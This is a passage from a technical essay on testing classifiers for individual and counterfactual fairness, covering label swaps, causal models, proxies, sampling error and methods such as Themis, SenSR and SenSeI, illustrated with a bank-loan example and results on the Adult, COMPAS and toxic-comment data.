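| Column swap | female | £32,000 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
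| Change carried through the causal model | female | £28,000 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Neither the column swap nor the test of counterfactual fairness is a stricter version of the other. The income-only classifier passes the column swap because it doesn't use the label, but it fails the test of counterfactual fairness by eight points. At a threshold of 75%, the bank would refuse the applicant as a woman. The classifier that uses income and sex fails the column swap by eight points but is counterfactually fair, because the 0.08 it adds for women exactly offsets the effect of their lower pay.

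Kusner and colleagues prove a general form of this result. In their example, an insurer knows whether a driver's car is red. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so raising the premium for red cars overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, a standard regression on both car colour and race subtracts the part of the preference for red that comes from race, and what remains depends only on aggressiveness. A regression on car colour alone cannot do this. The loan example has the same structure if repayment depends only on skill. If low pay itself causes people to default, the cancellation fails, because a regression on income and sex would include that effect too, and the applicant's score would still fall when his income dropped to £28,000.

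In realistic cases the first step rarely gives a single number. Kusner and colleagues analysed a survey of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race, sex and an unobserved quantity, "knowledge", all influence college grades, law school entrance exam scores and first-year law grades. A student's scores give a range of possible values for their knowledge, some more likely than others, so the test compares the resulting distributions of predictions.

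This test can detect discrimination through the label and through any feature that the label affects, but its result is only as accurate as the equations. If being male adds £1,000 to the applicant's income instead of £4,000, the altered income is £31,000, the income-only classifier gives 76%, and the bank approves the loan under either label. Better data could improve that estimate, but some of the assumptions can't be tested with any data. Suppose the background trait U is spread symmetrically around 4. Income could equal 20 + 2U for women and 40 − 2U for men, so that the trait raises women's pay and lowers men's. This model gives the same distribution of incomes within each group as the original, but it implies that a man on £36,000 would have earned £24,000 as a woman, where the original implies £32,000. The example is far-fetched, but Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely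 many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable could not single out the right one.

The auditor must also make a moral choice about which effects to carry through. A standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that turned most people away. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own will want to keep it fixed when changing the applicant's sex, while someone who thinks social pressure steered women away from the other departments may not. For the first view, Kusner and colleagues offer a "path-dependent" version of their definition, in which the auditor lists the unfair routes from sex to the decision and carries the change through only those.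 Chockler and Halpern build the same choice into their test by holding the allowed variables fixed. If a regulator allowed every feature except sex, their test would reduce to a column swap. In that sense a column swap is also a causal test, with the strong assumption that every route through the other features is acceptable.

The names of these tests don't reliably show what an auditor did. In *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, a review of clinical uses, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) reproduce the formal definition of counterfactual fairness but explain it as predictions staying the same when the attribute is "flipped", which a reader could easily take to mean a column swap. Readers who see a model described as counterfactually fair should check whether the test also changed the other features.

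### Records that could not exist

Swapping the group label may produce a record of someone who could not exist, or who is unlike anyone in the training data, and the model will still return a score. This problem does not arise when evaluators score real people.

The female "husband" shows how misleading that score can be. Suppose the bank trained its logistic regression only on married applicants, and that every man in the file is a "husband" and every woman a "wife". Sex and family relationship then never vary separately. The data can show that men who are husbands have log-odds 0.87 higher than otherwise similar women who are wives, but not how to split the 0.87 between the two entries. All four of the following models give identical predictions for every real applicant:

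| Log-odds added for "male" | Log-odds added for "husband" | Gap after column swap | Gap after linked swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0 points | 18 points |
| 0.37 | 0.50 | 7 points | 18 points |
| 0.87 | 0 | 18 points | 18 points |
| 2.00 | −1.13 | 46 points | 18 points |

The column swap can give any gap from 0 to 46 points, depending on how the algorithm happened to divide the weight. The linked swap always gives a gap of 18 points, because it compares the applicant with a kind of person who appears in the training data. More flexible models are even less predictable. A decision tree that has already split on "husband" may never use sex, and a neural network can produce almost any output for inputs far from its training data. Text classifiers have this weakness too. Garg and colleagues point out that if two identity words always appear in different contexts, a model can classify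 every real comment correctly but misclassify every altered one.

Discarding every unfamiliar record would be a mistake, though. If the training data contain no female bricklayers, changing a male bricklayer's sex forces the model to extrapolate. But a woman in that trade could apply for a loan and would receive the same score as the altered record, so the result matters even though the model had little data to learn from. An auditor can repair contradictory records, which no applicant will ever have, by changing the linked entries, and can report the unfamiliar but possible ones separately. Dropping both kinds would remove the people whose records are most typical of one sex, and the model may rely on sex the most for these people.

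Causal models help only partly. They adjust income when sex changes, but without an equation for family relationship, the altered record still lists the applicant as a husband, even though the sex is now female and the income is now £28,000.

### Whether race or sex can be changed alone

A deeper objection is that "the same person with another race" has no clear meaning, however carefully the auditor edits the file. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, raises it against courts and social scientists who define discrimination as the effect of race on how otherwise identical people are treated. She argues that, on the view most academics say they hold, race is a social position built up through slavery, segregation, immigration law and much else, and skin colour or a name is only a sign of it. Experimenters can vary the signs, as Eddie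 Murphy did in a 1984 sketch by putting on white make-up. But the social position affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so it makes little sense to speak of two people who are identical except for race. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the worry with a Black job candidate called Jamal who went to Howard University, a historically Black institution. If an experimenter makes him white but keeps the name and the degree, neither means what it did before.

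Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal models. These models require modularity, meaning that an analyst could, at least in principle, alter one cause and leave the other relationships intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, not causes or effects of it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In their view, the perception of mathematics as a male subject is likewise part of what sex means in our society. Applied to the loan example, this is an objection to the equation X = 20 + 4A + 2U itself, which represents lower pay as a separate consequence of sex. If lower pay is part of women's social position, it is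 unclear what the £28,000 refers to.

Weinberger reviews two of several replies that try to find something an experimenter can change. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 to study the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 to treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which an experiment can alter. Weinberger thinks the bundle view fails to explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that would tell employers something about race. On Weinberger's account, the experiment manipulates a signal by replacing the name with one the candidate might plausibly have had if white, while the candidate remains Black. An art dealer could similarly test whether authenticity affects prices by listing a genuine painting as a forgery. This works without turning the painting into a forgery, even if the value of authenticity is purely a social convention.

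This seems right about the résumé experiment, but it leaves open what the signal conveys. In their 2024 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perceiving someone's race often involves forming beliefs about their class or criminal record. If researchers hold those beliefs fixed, they no longer measure the whole effect of perceived race, but if they let the beliefs vary, they have to explain why acting on them counts as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that every test depends on a theory of what race is and a view about what fair treatment requires, and that researchers rarely state either. They do not conclude that testing is impossible.

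Mossé and colleagues accept much of this and try to make the theory explicit. They treat race as a summary of lower-level facts, in the way that "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red and is shown a crimson object, both the crimson and the red cause the pecking. Colour is still a cause even though an object cannot change from red to blue without changing shade. The mistake is to put colour and shade into one model as separate causes. Similarly, changing someone's race means changing some of the facts that make it up, and the researcher has to list which ones. Critics can then dispute the list. A name swap measures the effect of race only if changing the name has the same effect as changing the rest of the list, which is doubtful for many decisions.

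Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a collection of more specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if all of them together are not. They call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism about Race*, defends agnosticism on the question.

For a column swap, an auditor can avoid most of this dispute by making a claim only about how the model uses its input. A bank's model receives a list of entries and returns a number. If the number changes when the auditor changes only the entry for sex, the entry caused the change, regardless of what sex itself is. Chockler and Halpern similarly argue that a neural network's inputs cause its decision even though the network is not a causal model of the world. Garg and colleagues defend word substitution on similar grounds, since they alter the words in a text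 and not anybody's identity. On this reading, the 71% is the model's output for a record marked "female", not an estimate of how the applicant would have fared as a woman. The test of counterfactual fairness cannot be limited in this way, because its second and third steps are explicitly about what the person's life would have been like.

The narrower reading has a drawback, which is clearest when a bank has deleted the column for sex but marks down anyone entered as "wife". On that reading, the test shows only that the model uses the entry for family relationship, though most people would want to say that the bank is discriminating by sex. They would hesitate to say so if it marked down part-time workers instead. Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race, and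 calls this an under-appreciated puzzle. An auditor who changes "husband" to "wife" but leaves the working hours alone has already taken a position on the same puzzle for sex.

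## Estimating the test on held-out data

Once an auditor has decided which entries to change, running the test takes only some records and access to the model. Suppose the bank has the files of 5,000 past applicants. The procedure is:

1. Split the data at random, here into 4,000 people for training and 1,000 held out. If someone applied twice, keep both applications on the same side.
2. Train the model on the 4,000, and use only their records to choose its settings and the lending threshold.
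3. Freeze the model and its preprocessing, such as the rescaling of income and the filling in of blanks.
4. Copy each held-out record under every group label, changing linked entries by the chosen rule.
5. Score all the copies. If the model has a random element, score each copy many times and take the average.
6. For each person, compute the probability gap and note whether the decision changes.
7. Summarise the gaps and decisions for everyone together, and separately by the label in the original record.

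Step 3 is easy to get wrong because preprocessing often standardises a column by subtracting its average. If the software recalculated that average separately for the all-female and all-male files, the column for sex would be zero for everybody in both, and the gaps would vanish however heavily the model relied on sex. The breakdown in step 7 matters because the overall average mostly describes the larger group. If 90% of applicants are men, a penalty confined to typically female occupations would barely affect that average.

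The label test doesn't use data on who repaid. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, point out that most software tests need an "oracle", a source of correct answers, whereas here the auditor only has to compare two outputs. This is convenient for a bank, which learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and only after some time. The test can include people the bank refused and people who applied last week.

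Gaps can also be measured on training records, but they would not be typical. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, tends to give the people it was trained on scores close to 0 or 1 because it has partly memorised their outcomes. Those scores are far from the threshold, so decisions can look more stable than they would for new applicants. Decisions can also look less stable if the model memorised someone's outcome using their sex and the altered copy no longer matches.

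Held-out data no longer give a fair estimate if developers use them to choose the model. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of several ways of misusing test data on 2,047 datasets, using AUC, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well scores rank people. Fitting the preprocessing on all the data instead of only the training data changed the AUC by at most about 0.005, but choosing between models by their test results inflated it by 0.040 on average. Roth did not study label gaps, but a developer who tries ten models and reports the one with the smallest held-out gap will understate the gap for the same reason.

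### Sampling error

A different 1,000 applicants would have given a slightly different result. If 940 decisions are the same under both labels, the estimated decision consistency is c = 0.94. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value for all applicants, is

√(c(1 − c)/n) = √(0.94 × 0.06/1,000) ≈ 0.0075

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.925 to 0.955. The sample size n is still 1,000 even though everyone is scored twice, because both copies of a record belong to one person.

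The formula fails if no decision changes, because c = 1 gives a standard error of zero. Suppose changing the label would change a share p of all decisions. The chance of seeing no changes among 1,000 people is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore put the upper 95% limit on p at about 0.3%. For a bank with 200,000 applicants a year, that limit could mean about 600 changed decisions a year.

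If the model is deterministic, a single changed decision proves that it lacks exact consistency, so statistics are needed only to estimate how common such changes are. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses this in an audit that neutralises features linked to a protected group and runs the real model again. The audit flags a decision only if the outcome changes, so every flag has a concrete example. It requires two model runs per applicant and misses any proxy that the auditor did not list.

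The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty in the mean absolute gap. The auditor draws 1,000 people from the held-out data with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each person's scores together. The auditor computes the mean gap, repeats the draw several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness adjustments to early warning systems, used 5,000 draws for each of its group measures. The bootstrap doesn't work for the maximum gap, because no draw can contain a gap larger than the largest one observed.

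Pairing makes the estimates much more precise. Suppose applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, but the signed gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.03. If the auditor scored a random 500 applicants as men and the other 500 as women, as in a correspondence study, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 0.013. Scoring all 1,000 under both labels reduces it to less than 0.001. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that standard fairness toolkits lose this precision because they are not designed for paired records. It mentions the signed-rank test and McNemar's test as methods that use the pairing.

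McNemar's test counts the decisions that change in each direction and asks whether the imbalance is larger than fair coin tosses would produce. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, applied a version of it to models that predict whether people released from prison will reoffend. Joshi changed the race in every record. These are the results for the 10,949 White people:

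| Model | Changes in one direction | Changes in the other | Decision consistency | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 | 15 | 99.7% | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 136 | 153 | 97.4% | 0.33 |
| Gradient boosting | 230 | 48 | 97.5% | below 0.001 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 265 | 0 | 97.6% | below 0.001 |

Race altered the random forest's predictions for 289 people, more than for any other model, but the result is not statistically significant because changes in opposite directions nearly balance. The p-value alone therefore can't show that race made no difference to the model's predictions. The paired t-test has the same limitation because it tests whether the mean signed difference is zero. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies this t-test to medical images that a generative model has altered. One version of its test compares each altered image with the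 generator's reconstruction of the original, which should prevent the generator's own distortions from being counted as an effect of the sensitive attribute.

Developers with little data often use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train ten models that each leave out one fold, and test each model on the fold it did not see. The ten results are not independent, because any two of the models share eight of the nine folds they were trained on. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that the usual intervals for prediction error can therefore be much too narrow. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. In Roth's collection, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained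 it only 55% of the time. In the same paper's tests of group fairness, Joshi mistakenly treats 250 folds as 250 independent samples.

Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. By analogy, label gaps averaged over ten models describe the training method rather than the particular model an applicant faces.

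These intervals don't account for uncertainty about how the auditor made the altered record, such as an error in the causal model used to test counterfactual fairness. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) computes the range of effects compatible with the data when the causal model is only partly known. In one analysis of who is assigned high risk, the effect of age through other features could be anywhere from about −10 to +10 percentage points, so the analysis couldn't establish its direction.

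### Choosing which records to test

Held-out applicants are the natural choice for estimating how often changing the group label changes the prediction in practice, provided that future applicants resemble them. But they may include few people of some kinds, such as the female bricklayers in the earlier example. An auditor can test a wider range of applicants by generating records.

Galhotra and colleagues built a tool called Themis that does this from a schema, a list of the values each feature can take. Its causal discrimination score is the share of all possible inputs for which changing the chosen attributes can change the decision. This is one minus decision consistency, calculated over every combination the schema allows instead of over real people. Since nobody can run every combination, Themis draws records uniformly at random and tries the alternative labels on each until one changes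 the output. It stops when

z · √(p(1 − p)/r) < ε

where p is the share of records with a change so far, r is the number of records drawn, ε is the acceptable error, and z depends on the confidence level. For 99% confidence and an error of five points, about 660 records are enough whatever p turns out to be. If no change has occurred yet, the left-hand side is zero, so Themis also needs a minimum number of records to avoid stopping too soon.

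Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems, trained on the Adult data or on German credit records. Twelve used published methods for avoiding discrimination, including a decision tree designed to avoid discrimination by gender on the Adult data. That tree's shares of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender reversed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. Most of these reversals cancelled out in the group comparison. Changing race reversed 38.40% of the tree's predictions, so nearly equalizing the shares for men and women did not prevent its predictions from depending on race.

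In a model with no fairness adjustment, changing race alone reversed 0.05% of predictions, while changing race and country together could reverse 98.1%. This suggests that the two attributes interact, but part of the jump may come from the number of alternatives tried, since the Adult data include dozens of countries.

The scores also contain visible sampling error. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the causal score cannot be lower than the difference between groups, just as the gap in callback rates was a minimum for the share of decisions that changed with the name. But for one version they report a group difference of 8.90% and a causal score of 7.20%, so the errors in the two estimates must add up to at least 1.7 percentage points.

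A larger problem is that uniform draws ignore how features are related. A 17-year-old widower with a doctorate is as likely to be drawn as an ordinary applicant, so the 11.27% is a share of the inputs the schema allows, not of the population. Galhotra and colleagues call a score computed on a realistic set of inputs "apparent" discrimination. They prefer the full schema for some purposes because real data may not show a dependence on the group label that would appear with future inputs.

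Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, measured how unrealistic such records are. They scored generated records by how hard it was to tell them from real ones using logistic regression, with higher scores meaning harder. On the Adult data, uniform draws scored 0.01, while records from two generative models trained on the real data scored 0.74 and 0.78. The generative models did much worse on some other datasets, so an auditor should check generated records before relying on them.

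Other tools search for failures directly. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes a search algorithm that takes two records differing only in the sensitive attribute and alters the other features of both, to find as many pairs as possible for which the model's outputs differ. This helps developers find bugs, but the number of failures found does not give a failure rate, because it depends on how long the search runs. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that these methods typically report that discriminatory cases exist without quantifying statistical significance. The searches can also produce records of implausible people, a weakness that *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) attributes to several of the best-known tools.

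Monjezi and colleagues estimate the worst case statistically. They compute how much each person's probability of a good outcome would rise under the other label, fit a curve to the largest rises, and use it to predict the largest rise in a given number of future queries. Where a group has too few extreme cases, they add synthetic records. In a neural network trained on the Adult data, relabelling White people as Black lowered the probability of a high-income prediction by 0.04 on average, and relabelling Black people as White raised it by 0.03. Although these averages are similar in size, the largest gain they expected in 1,000 queries was 0.14 for a White person relabelled as Black and 0.42 for a Black person relabelled as White. These estimates depend on the curve holding beyond the observed data and on future applicants resembling the records used to fit it.

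### A hypothesis test based on a search

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, combine a search with a formal test. The auditor supplies a measure of distance between people that ignores differences tied to sex or race. Starting from each audited person, an algorithm adjusts the features step by step to increase the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, with a penalty for changes that make the person less similar to the original. It then divides the final loss by the starting loss. If the model treats similar people alike, the ratio should be close to 1.

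The null hypothesis is that the average ratio in the population is at most 1.25. Maity and colleagues adapted this tolerance from the US four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For n people with an average ratio S and a standard deviation V, the test statistic is

T = S − 1.645 · V/√n

The auditor rejects the hypothesis if T exceeds 1.25. In large samples, this rule wrongly fails an acceptable model at most about 5% of the time. Suppose S is 1.40 and V is 1.2. With 400 people, T is 1.30 and the model fails. With 100 people, T is 1.20 and the model doesn't fail, although the average ratio is the same. A model may therefore avoid rejection only because the audit included too few people or the search stopped too early.

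They tried the test on income models for the Adult data that received neither race nor gender, so all of them would have passed a column swap. To define the distance, they trained two more models to predict gender and race, and ignored differences along the combinations of features those models used. Over ten repetitions, the test rejected an ordinary neural network every time, with an average T of 3.68. It never rejected a network trained with the individual-fairness method of Yurochkin and colleagues, which had an average T of 1.02. That network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on high and low earners) was 76.5%, compared with 81.7% for the ordinary network. Its training also used a distance constructed in the same way as the test's, which gave it an advantage. The test always rejected a model trained to equalise group outcomes, whose average T of 5.71 was higher than the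 ordinary network's.

This test can detect dependence through proxies, but it requires more than the label swap does. The auditor needs the true outcomes to calculate the loss and the model's internals to guide the search, so the method is mostly limited to insiders. The model must also be independent of the audit data. A higher loss doesn't always mean worse treatment. For an applicant who later defaulted, the loss rises when the model predicts a higher chance of repayment, even though that prediction would have helped the applicant get the loan.

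### Variation between retrained models

An interval for a frozen model does not show whether next year's version would behave the same way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied how much decisions depend on the particular training sample. They typically drew 101 bootstrap samples of the training data, trained a model on each, and scored the same held-out people with all of them. A person's self-consistency is the probability that two of these models agree:

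1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Of the B models, B₀ predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes". If 90 of 101 models predict "yes", self-consistency is 0.80. If the split is 51 to 50, it is just under 0.50, about what choosing at random with equal odds would give.

When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, about half the people had self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was effectively 0.5. Cooper and colleagues also found that most differences in error rates between groups nearly disappeared when they combined many models and declined to predict for the people with the lowest self-consistency. They conclude that studies relying on a handful of models can mistake variation between models for unfairness.

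Their results do not show that label gaps would shrink too. An auditor can check this by running the label test on each retrained model with the same held-out people. If the gap for women is between six and eight points in all 101 models, the training process reliably produces it. If the gap ranges from −5 to +5 points, the frozen model still treats its applicants differently by sex, but retraining might reverse the direction.

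The effect of changing the label on decisions can also be compared with the effect of retraining. If changing the label alters 6% of decisions and retraining alters 20%, many of the bank's decisions were already unstable. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that the people whose predictions differ between nearly equally accurate models are mostly close to the threshold. Changes of label also tend to reverse decisions there, but those reversals still matter because a consistent penalty for women would remain even if the bank combined models to average out random variation.

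### Missing labels and small groups

The label test can work even when nobody recorded the applicant's sex. The auditor scores the record once as "male" and once as "female" and compares the results, without knowing which is true. However, the auditor can't break the results down by original group. Linked entries still need care, because a file with a blank for sex may contain "husband". If the model accepts "unknown" as a value, the auditor should test it as a third label, since people who decline to answer could be penalised for it. If the model has no field for the label, the auditor can use Maughan and colleagues' measure of proxy use.

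In *Fairness Theatre*, the test set contained only 42 people of unknown gender. If no decisions changed in a label test on 42 people, the true share of decisions that change could still be as high as 7%. If three changed, the estimate would be 7.1%, and the usual formula would give an interval from −0.6% to 14.9%, which includes impossible negative values. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 1.5% to 19.5%.

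*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) observes that group fairness estimates for minority subgroups can be very unreliable even in large datasets, and that the number of subgroups grows exponentially as auditors combine attributes. Small groups affect the label test less, because an auditor can relabel all 1,000 held-out applicants as Black women over 60 and measure how the model's predictions change, even if only four applicants fit that description. But those four are the only evidence about how the label affects people who actually have it, whose jobs and credit histories may differ from everyone else's. Synthetic records can fill out the group, as in Monjezi and colleagues' method, but a generator trained on only four such people has little basis for producing realistic new records.

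## What makes a model pass or fail

A model that gives every applicant the same prediction has perfect prediction consistency, because a constant output can't change with the group label. Yurochkin and Sun point this out about their own definition of individual fairness, which doesn't account for whether the predictions are right. A consistency score therefore means little without a measure of accuracy.

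A more common way to pass a column swap is to withhold the group label from the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that any model whose inputs exclude the protected attribute meets this definition, even if the other features reveal that attribute.

### How proxies replace a deleted label

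The most accurate prediction a model can make without the label is an average of the predictions it would make with each label:

p(x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · p(x, a)

P(a | x) is the probability that someone with features x has the label a. Suppose that, among applicants with the same finances, 78% of men and 71% of women repay. The bank deletes the column for sex but keeps occupation and shopping history, which matter here only as clues to sex. If an applicant's features make P(man | x) 95%, the model predicts that his chance of repaying is 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.71, or 77.7%. For a woman whose features make P(woman | x) 95%, it predicts 71.4%. The gap between them shrinks only from 7 points to about 6.3, so a bank that requires a predicted chance of at least 75% still approves him and refuses her.

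With perfect proxies, deleting the label does not change the predictions for real applicants. In the earlier file where every man was a "husband" and every woman a "wife", a logistic regression trained without the sex column would assign the whole 0.87 difference in log-odds to "husband".

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how strong the proxies are in several standard datasets by training models to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features. The AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.935 for sex in the Adult income data, 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays, 0.794 for age in German credit records and 0.694 for race in the COMPAS data on reoffending.

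They then tested what strong proxies do when the training data are biased. They relabelled some of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, trained a classifier without the entry for sex, and tested it on unaltered data. With no relabelling, the classifier correctly identified high earners at a rate eight percentage points higher for men than for women. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened this gap to 21 points, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55. All of these classifiers would pass a column swap. On COMPAS, where the proxies for race are weaker, the same procedure had no statistically significant effect.

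Ceccon and colleagues also found that biased training labels did less damage on the Adult dataset as they removed the strongest proxies one by one. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this stricter policy suppression, but warns that a model can lose useful information when developers remove group membership.

### Income predictions on the Adult data

The best-known attempt to train a model for consistency, rather than just delete the label, is SenSR (sensitive subspace robustness), which Yurochkin and colleagues published in 2019. They tested it with small neural networks on the Adult data (45,222 people) and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test records. They made four copies of each test record, one for every combination of sex and race (white or non-white), and measured the share of people whose four predictions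 agreed. They also made two copies of each test record that differed only in whether the person was listed as a "husband" or a "wife". Some of these copies are contradictory, such as those describing female husbands or husbands who have never married.

The table adds a constant model, whose results follow from the definitions, and SenSeI (sensitive set invariance), which Yurochkin and Sun tested on the same task in 2020. Balanced accuracy is again the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on low earners. For the last column, Yurochkin and colleagues compared how often the model was right about men and about women within each income class, and took the larger of the two differences.

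| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency for sex and race | Consistency for husband/wife | Largest accuracy gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.865 | 0.848 | 21.6 points |
| Projection | 82.7% | 1.00 | 0.868 | 19.2 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.841 | 0.807 | 11.0 points |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.984 | 0.934 | 8.7 points |
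| SenSeI | 76.8% | 0.963 | 0.945 | 5.3 points |

The ordinary network's prediction depended on the entries for sex and race for 13.5% of people.

Projection removes information from the records before training. Yurochkin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict sex from the other features, which gave them a weighted combination of features that separates men from women. They removed this combination from every record, along with the entries for sex and race. This is another case of unawareness: the network scores a perfect 1.00 because it never receives the entries that the test changes.

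Apart from that score, little changed. Switching "husband" and "wife" still reversed 13.2% of predictions, compared with 15.2% for the ordinary network, and the accuracy gap between men and women shrank by only 2.4 points. Removing one weighted combination of features leaves every other combination of them available. Changing "husband" to "wife" moves a record in one direction, and projection removes only the part of that movement along the removed combination. If the two directions are 37 degrees apart, 60% of the movement remains.

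Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier alongside a second model that predicts people's sex and race from the classifier's output. Training adjusts the classifier to predict income well and to make the second model's predictions worse. This roughly halved the accuracy gap between men and women, but both consistency scores were lower than the ordinary network's. The husband/wife score was lower by about five standard errors, while the sex and race score was lower by less than two, a difference that could be chance.

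This is probably because the method is designed to reduce the gap between groups, while the network still receives the entry for sex. If proxies pull women's scores down, the easiest correction is to raise the score whenever the entry is "female". That narrows the gap by making predictions depend on the label. Yurochkin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and concluded only that group fairness does not imply individual fairness. Galhotra and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the decision tree that treated men and women almost equally as groups.

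### How SenSR and SenSeI train

SenSR starts from the same three ingredients as projection (the entry for sex, the entry for race and the combination that predicts sex) but leaves them in the data. It uses a distance between people, d, that ignores differences in these three directions. On Adult, the algorithm then repeated the following steps 12,000 times:

1. Draw a small batch of training records, half of them from high earners.
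2. For each record xᵢ with true outcome y, search for the altered record x that maximises ℓ(x, y) − λ · d(x, xᵢ)². Here ℓ is the model's loss and λ is a price on distance.
3. Raise λ if the altered records have moved further than a set limit on average, and lower it if they have moved less.
4. Adjust the model so that it predicts the true outcomes better on the altered records.

Step 2 does not penalize movement in the three ignored directions, so the search can change sex, race and their linked features freely but is penalized for changing anything else. (Maity and colleagues later used a similar search for their audit.) A network that relies on the entry for sex does badly on the altered records, and step 4 reduces that reliance. The husband and wife entries were not among the three directions, but consistency for them still rose from 0.848 to 0.934, probably because they help to predict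 sex and so contribute to the combination.

SenSR lowered balanced accuracy by four points. Some loss is hard to avoid on these data, in which 31% of men but only 11% of women have high incomes. Any information that reveals a person's sex therefore helps to predict the recorded outcome, and SenSR trains the model to rely less on that information.

SenSeI keeps the search but changes what it looks for. It minimises

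L(h) + ρ · R(h)

where L is the ordinary loss on the original records. R is the largest average difference in output that the search can produce between records and their altered versions while keeping within a limit on distance. In step 2, the algorithm looks for the altered record whose output differs most from the original's, again with a price on distance. In step 4, it reduces the ordinary loss and this difference together. The developer chooses ρ, and a larger value gives more weight to consistency.

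The two searches can produce different results for the same person. Suppose someone who repaid a loan has a score of 0.78, and an altered version of the record scores 0.99. SenSR's search would not select that version, because 0.99 is a better prediction for someone who repaid, but SenSeI's search would count the difference of 0.21 as a problem. Yurochkin and Sun argue that SenSR ties fairness to accuracy, whereas SenSeI's ρ lets developers choose the balance between them. On Adult, with ρ set to 40, SenSeI did slightly better than SenSR for husband/wife and slightly worse for sex and race, and lost another two points of balanced accuracy.

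A model can also learn to pass one particular test. In a second experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether words are positive or negative, then gave it 94 first names. The ordinary classifier's log-odds of "positive" were on average 7.01 higher for names typical of white Americans than for names typical of African Americans. SenSR cut this gap to 0.30 when its distance measure ignored differences among popular New York baby names, and to 0.11 when it ignored differences among the 94 test names.

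They then compared two sentences that proposed going out for Italian or Mexican food. The ordinary classifier's gap was 4.10. Training with the New York names reduced it to 0.23, but training with the test's own names reduced it only to 1.11, even though those names had produced the better result on the test. An auditor should therefore keep some of the altered records secret from the developers, just as evaluators hold out data.

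### Toxic comments and occupations

In each of ten repetitions of their experiment with toxic comments, Yurochkin and Sun trained with a random 25 of the 50 identity words and tested with all 50, so the check included words they had not trained with. Their method, SenSeI, raised the share of comments whose prediction stayed the same across all 50 words from 62.1% to 77.3%, while balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1%.

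Consistency improved more for the predicted probabilities than for the verdicts. The average standard deviation of the probabilities across the 50 versions of a comment fell by 60%, from 0.072 to 0.029, while the share of comments with at least one changed verdict fell by 40%, from 37.9% to 22.7%.

SenSR reached 72.9% on the same test. Garg and colleagues' training method, which penalises differences in the model's output between a comment and a version with a randomly chosen substitution, reached 76.3%. The reported uncertainty on each of the three figures is between four and five points, so the experiment doesn't show which method is best. The test also includes toxic comments, and Garg and colleagues warned that equal scores can be wrong for these. Some of the remaining differences in prediction may therefore be correct, and the training methods may have removed others that were also correct.

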